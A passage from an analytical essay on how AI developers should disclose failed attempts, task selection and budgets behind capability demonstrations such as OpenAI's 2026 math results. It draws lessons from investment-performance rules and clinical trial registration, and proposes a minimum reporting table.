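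Leech and colleagues compared the October results with a list OpenAI didn't write, the 500 most important open problems as ranked by AI models, and found that the results include 90 of them. That is a success rate of 18% if OpenAI tried all 500, and higher if it tried fewer. This is some evidence that the 372 successes aren't mostly obscure questions nobody had worked on. However, the count includes apparent proofs that mathematicians hadn't finished checking, and the ranking is only the judgment of AI models.

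### Mathematicians who are satisfied and those who want more

Many mathematicians were impressed by the October results even without a success rate. According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote of the zeta result that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques applied to two unrelated problems.

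These reactions are consistent with how mathematicians judge people. They don't ask a Fields medallist for a list of failed attempts, because the medal is for the theorem. That standard is fair for judging whether an AI system has ever done work of this quality. It is less useful to Wu, who had tried many times to settle one of the problems, about Thompson's group F, with ChatGPT. He guessed that he hadn't had the newest model or enough tokens, but he can't tell from the published success which he lacked.

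Wilton complained that OpenAI hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed, and called this information "a necessary requirement for any serious scientific discussion". The complaint about failures seems overstated, because OpenAI did give the total of about 4,000. But the total doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems, and without knowing that, it's hard to apply the 9.3% to anything else.

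In August, Willison had wanted to see the prompts. Others object that they can't examine or use the model itself. The mathematicians advising OpenAI asked it to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, but it refused, saying that it needed such evaluations to develop its tools and was working to release the model responsibly. With access, outsiders could run tests that no disclosure about the original runs can replace. At three hours of Pro computation per attempt, a mathematician could run one of the solved problems ten times for perhaps $1,000 to $10,000 to see how often the model proves it again, then try ten similar problems that OpenAI didn't choose.

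## What developers should report about their attempts

Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI hadn't shared how it selected its problems or how often it failed. Investment firms and drug companies also have results they would rather not publish, but rules now limit what they can leave out. AI developers could adopt many of these rules and learn from the ways firms have got round them.

### Rules for advertising investment returns

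A firm that manages money for a hundred clients can attract more clients by advertising whichever account did best. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, runs a voluntary code that prohibits this. Under its *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019), a firm that claims to follow the code must group its accounts into composites. A composite contains all the accounts that the firm runs with a similar strategy, and its return is the average of those accounts' returns, weighted by the money in each. Every separate client account must go into at least one composite if the client pays fees and leaves the firm free to carry out its strategy.

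Suppose a firm runs one strategy for three clients, whose accounts of $10 million, $30 million and $60 million return 20%, 5% and 2%. The composite return is 4.7%, and the firm can't present the 20% as the strategy's record. An older edition of CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* explains that firms could otherwise move their poor performers into a group of "unmarketed" portfolios.

A firm must show at least five years of results, or results for the composite's whole life if it is younger, and build up to ten years. Outside verification is optional. The code also has gaps. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS Standards Conference* (2020) notes that the latest edition relaxed the rule for pooled funds, which a firm must now include only if they fit a composite's definition. CFA Institute's *Reconciling the GIPS Standards and the SEC Marketing Rule* (2022) adds that the code has no specific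 requirement for portfolios that a firm starts with its own money, so it doesn't clearly prevent a firm from using incubation to build a flattering record.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates how investment advisers advertise. Its marketing rule, set out in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), prohibits advisers from including or excluding results "in a manner that is not fair and balanced". The rule doesn't cover mutual fund advertisements, and private funds are exempt from its requirement on time periods. The rule's main provisions have fairly close counterparts in AI.

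| What an adviser advertises | What the adviser must also do | Counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Any return | Show one, five and ten years with equal prominence | Show results for several budgets |
| One of several similar portfolios | Include all of them, unless leaving some out makes no material improvement | Include every task of the same kind |
| A few investments from a portfolio | Provide or offer the whole portfolio's results | Publish all the outputs behind the sample |
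| A backtest or projection | Explain the assumptions and risks | Explain how the test differed from ordinary use |

In March 2025, the SEC's staff began allowing advisers to show a few investments' returns before fees only, provided that the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees appear at least as prominently, according to the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (updated January 2026). By the same reasoning, an AI developer's best sample does little harm if the full record of attempts appears next to it.

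The SEC issued an order against Titan, an investment app that had advertised returns of up to 2,700% a year for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year. With compounding, a gain of about 21% every three weeks produces 2,700% a year. Annualized the same way, Qwen3-Max's 22.3% gain in 17 days of Alpha Arena would be about 7,400% a year.

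### Evidence that the investment rules work

In 2004 the SEC required most US hedge fund advisers to register, and in 2006 a court revoked the requirement. Dimmock and Gerken (2013) found that newly registered funds misreported their returns less than before, relative to funds that were already registered, and that misreporting rose again among funds that deregistered. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, studied three such regulatory changes and also found that regulation reduced misreporting. Much of that regulation let a fund ignore a requirement as long as it disclosed doing so.

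Both studies concern rules older than the marketing rule, and misreporting a return is a different offence from advertising a real but unusual one. The studies show that oversight can change what firms publish, but they are only indirect evidence about cherry-picking.

The evidence on GIPS is weaker. *GIPS and Hedge Funds* found that firms claiming compliance charge lower performance fees, but their past performance isn't significantly different from that of other firms. The compliant firms were also smaller and had less experienced managers, so they may have adopted the standards to win trust. The comparison doesn't show whether adopting them stopped any firm from picking its best accounts.

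Clients provide some of the pressure to comply. Confluence's *Beyond Compliance* reports a 2024 survey in which 68% of asset owners, such as pension funds, required GIPS compliance or asked about it when hiring managers of easily traded assets. Only 19% required it. The number of compliant firms hasn't changed dramatically, according to GARP (2026).

Investment consultants, who recommend fund managers to pension schemes, have had more freedom to choose how they present their own record. *Virtual Reality?*, by Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, used confidential data to check British consultants' claims that their recommendations added value. The consultants had included simulated and backfilled returns, dropped some products without explanation, and used time periods that let them leave out recommendations that had done badly. According to the University of Oxford's *'Shining a bright light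 into a dark corner'*, they claimed an extra return of 1.73% a year, which was 1.95 percentage points too high. Their recommendations had therefore done worse than the comparison by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

### How trial registration exposes missing results

Composites work only if a firm honestly lists its accounts. Medical regulators instead make researchers announce an experiment before they know how it will turn out. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* describes the US rules for many drug and device trials. Researchers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its main completion date. If they don't post results, the registry still lists the trial, so anyone can see that the results are missing.

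The FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, found no results for 29.6% of the completed studies that were very likely subject to this requirement. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Compliance was poor, but the FDA could calculate the figure and identify whom to contact only because it had a registry. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI demonstrations because they have no such registry.

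Weak enforcement probably explains some of the gap. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. Some researchers have also left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid posting results, according to *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. Many trials are never registered, although *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

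Registration can also stop researchers from changing the definition of success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American heart trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to name their main outcome in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. The 25 published later were all registered beforehand, and two (8%) found a significant benefit.

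Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main one, almost half the trials could have reported a success, not far from the old rate.

The drop from 57% to 8% probably overstates the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin reject several other explanations, such as tougher comparison treatments, but their list of trials suggests that a change in the outcomes measured also contributed. More than half of the early successes were on measures like blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to prevent. The 12 successes on other measures are better evidence, because they show directly how much choice of measure researchers would have had.

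### What mathematicians have asked AI developers to disclose

In 2026, two groups of mathematicians proposed rules for AI results. The *Leiden Declaration* came out on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. After a survey that drew more than 600 replies, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) issued its recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released its 372 results.

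The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is mostly about authorship, credit and the independence of mathematics. It also objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and to their using "specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of their products. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is more specific about what a company should publish.

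| Subject | AGMAI | Leiden Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Failed problems | For a large release, how many "of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve" | Silent |
| Choice of problems | How AI "came to be used on that particular problem" | Silent |
| Attempts per problem | Not in its list of technical norms | Silent |
| Prompts | "the prompts used" | Silent |
| Computation | "the time taken, and the estimated cost of computation" for each result | A "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in papers |

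AGMAI's request would have done most to clarify OpenAI's August announcement, because nobody outside the company knew whether the ten solved problems were out of 20 attempted or 1,000. But it asks for the number of failures only when a lab releases many results at once, so a lab could avoid reporting failures by announcing one famous theorem at a time. Labs could also dispute which problems are of "comparable difficulty", since a problem tends to look harder after the model has failed to solve it. And a lab could comply with every item while making 50 attempts at each problem and reporting the cost of only the successful attempt.

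Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October to discuss similar questions, but none of the ten top recommendations in the resulting Harvard CMSA report, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), mentions failed attempts. Of the tests described so far, FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to meeting a full rule, because it fixes the problems and the number of attempts before a model starts.

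### A minimum report

A developer could report the essential facts about a demonstration in a short table. This example is for an imaginary developer who demonstrates a school timetable program like the one discussed at the start. The right-hand column shows which false impression each item prevents.

| Item | Example | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and when the developer fixed them | Ten schools, listed on 3 March, before the first run | The system can do other tasks like the one shown |
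| Attempts and successes on each task | Four attempts per school, with 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 successes at five schools and none at the rest | The success shown is typical |
| Budget per attempt | 20 minutes and $2, for failures as well | Users with less time or money will get the same result |
| How the developer picked the output | The first program to pass the check | The system can recognise its own good outputs |
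| Human help | One published prompt, no hints or edits | The system worked alone |
| How the developer checked success | A program tested every rule | The output does what the task required |

A reader can calculate from these six rows that the system succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts, or 27.5%, at a cost of about $7 per success. It succeeded at least once for half of the schools, but every time for only two. For a head teacher at another school, the 27.5% is a very rough estimate because results vary so much between schools. A margin of error calculated as if the 40 attempts were independent would be little more than half as wide as it should be.

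The date on the task list matters because a developer could try a hundred schools and then publish a list of the best ten. Every number in the table would be accurate, but the rate would apply only to schools that suited the system. The number of attempts per task should include any that the developer made on the same schools while choosing the prompt.

Developers should count failed attempts as well as successes in the budget they report. They should also say whether they used an answer key to pick the output, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results showed how hard it can be to pick the right one without a key.

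Human help is the hardest item to define, since someone always writes the prompt. Publishing the prompt mostly solves this, because readers can then spot a hint like the one Google gave Gemini about rock, paper, scissors. Developers should also report any restarts, edits and suggestions made during a run.

An otherwise accurate report can still mislead if the result was poorly checked. Devin's Upwork video would have been misleading even with a full count of attempts, because the client had asked for something different from what Devin did. For a mathematical result, the developer should say who compared the formal statement with the original problem and who searched for earlier solutions.

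A developer who claims only that a theorem is true needs to report only the item on checking. The other five are needed if the announcement also suggests that the system can solve problems of that kind.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies may want to keep their failures secret, which is partly reasonable. Rivals could use a list of unsolved problems to find a system's weaknesses, and even an announced success shows them which problems are within reach. But the number of failures reveals much less than the list, just as a composite return doesn't reveal a firm's trades. Developers could also publish the details after a delay, as trial researchers are allowed to, or withhold an item and say so, as hedge funds could under some of the rules Honigsberg studied.

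A developer can prove when it fixed a private list of tasks. Before the first run, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list. In practice nobody can recover a suitably prepared list from its code, but once the developer publishes the list, anyone can recalculate the code and check whether a task has been removed. A dishonest developer could prepare several lists and reveal only the one with the best results, so developers would have to put their codes in a public registry where outsiders could count them.

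Developers can also define "attempt" in a way that makes the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a team starts 100 runs, stops 60 after ten minutes because they look hopeless, and gets ten successes from the other 40. By counting only those 40, it could report a success rate of 25% instead of 10%. The simplest safeguard is to count every run that received the task, including those that crashed or that staff stopped. Reporting the project's total computation is a useful backup, because the computation per success is the same however the team defines an attempt. An auditor could also compare the total with the developer's usage records.

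Software agents make an attempt harder to define because they search within a single attempt. Google DeepMind's proof agent could run 3,000 sessions on one problem before stopping. If the agent chooses the final output using only information it would have in ordinary use, the discarded drafts are part of how it works and their cost belongs in the budget. If staff choose the output, or a program chooses it using a hidden answer key, each draft is a separate attempt. An agent that succeeds in one $600 attempt could then be compared fairly with a system that needs a hundred $6 attempts and a person to check them.

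Developers can also pad a full count with easy tasks. If a system solves all of 90 easy tasks and one of ten hard ones, its overall success rate is 91%. An older system that solves only the easy tasks would score 90%. Developers can make the padding visible by reporting results for each task, and can show how small the improvement is by running the older system on the same list. Outsiders can still disagree about which tasks are easy, but they can regroup the results themselves.

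Finally, no reporting rule binds the public, whose choice of what to share can mislead as much as a developer's choice of what to post. The SEC's rule covers testimonials that advisers pay for, and a similar AI rule could cover paid posts and examples that a company republishes, but not an unpaid user's lucky screenshot. The best remedy is for developers to publish success rates that readers can rely on instead. If a developer had tested its system on 1,000 schools and published a success rate of 5%, one more successful timetable on social media would hardly change anyone's estimate of how often the system works.

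### Choosing between counts, pass@k, fixed lists and outside tests

The number of attempts is easy to report, and for a poem or a film clip it may be all a reader needs. But it doesn't show whether the developer chose a prompt that favored the model. Pass@k doesn't show this either. It also requires an objective test of success, and it suits only users who can make many attempts and keep one.

Fixed task lists prevent developers from dropping the tasks their systems fail, and they allow fair comparisons between systems. But they are expensive and go out of date. Running one model through FrontierMath Erdős can cost $20,400 at the nominal limit of $300 per conjecture. People or AI systems had solved a quarter of the problems on the list by late October, and later models may have those solutions in their training data.

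Outside testing removes most of the need to trust the developer, but outsiders often have little money and no access to unreleased systems. Answer.AI's trial of Devin covered only 20 tasks, which left a wide margin of error. A developer's own count over thousands of tasks would be far more precise, if the count were honest and the tasks representative.

Claims about capability are best tested when outsiders choose the tasks and check the outputs, and the developer's system runs with a stated budget. First Proof's second batch came close to this. If that is impractical, the developer should publish the result of every attempt on a list of tasks fixed in advance. This record is more informative than an attempt count or pass@k, because readers can calculate both from it but can't reconstruct it from either.

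### Reading a demonstration when the developer discloses nothing

Most demonstrations come without any of this information, so readers have to consider a range of possible attempt counts. One way to start is to ask how low the success rate $p$ could be without making the demonstration a surprise. If a surprise means something with less than a 5% chance, the lowest plausible rate for $n$ independent attempts comes from solving

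$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

To have a 5% chance of at least one success, a system needs a success rate of 5% with one attempt, but only about 0.5% with 10 attempts, 0.05% with 100 and 0.005% with 1,000. A reader who can't rule out 1,000 attempts therefore can't rule out a success rate of one in 20,000.

A reader can also average over the possible numbers of attempts. The table compares a system that succeeds 30% of the time with several weaker ones, assuming that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts all seem equally likely and that the developer would have shown any success.

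| Success rate of the weaker system | Chance that it produces a success to show | Likelihood ratio in favour of the 30% system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 43% | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 4.4 |
| One in $10^{12}$ (guessing) | about 1 in 3.6 billion | about 3 billion |

The demonstration barely distinguishes a 30% success rate from 10% or 1%, and is only moderate evidence against 0.1%. But if the developer used a reliable check and the system did the work itself, the demonstration almost rules out guessing.

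The equal weights are arbitrary, and readers can choose better ones by considering how much time or money each attempt takes. Anyone can generate a hundred poems in an afternoon, so it's quite possible that someone made a thousand attempts to get one poem. A hundred attempts at Carlini's C compiler would have cost about $2 million, so one or a few attempts is a much better guess. For a stranger's popular post, even a thousand may be far too low, because everyone else's attempts count too.

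A developer's silence about its attempts is currently weak evidence of a poor record, because developers with good records often say nothing too. If reporting became normal, a developer whose system succeeded in three out of four attempts would have an obvious reason to say so, and readers could assume that silent developers had done worse.
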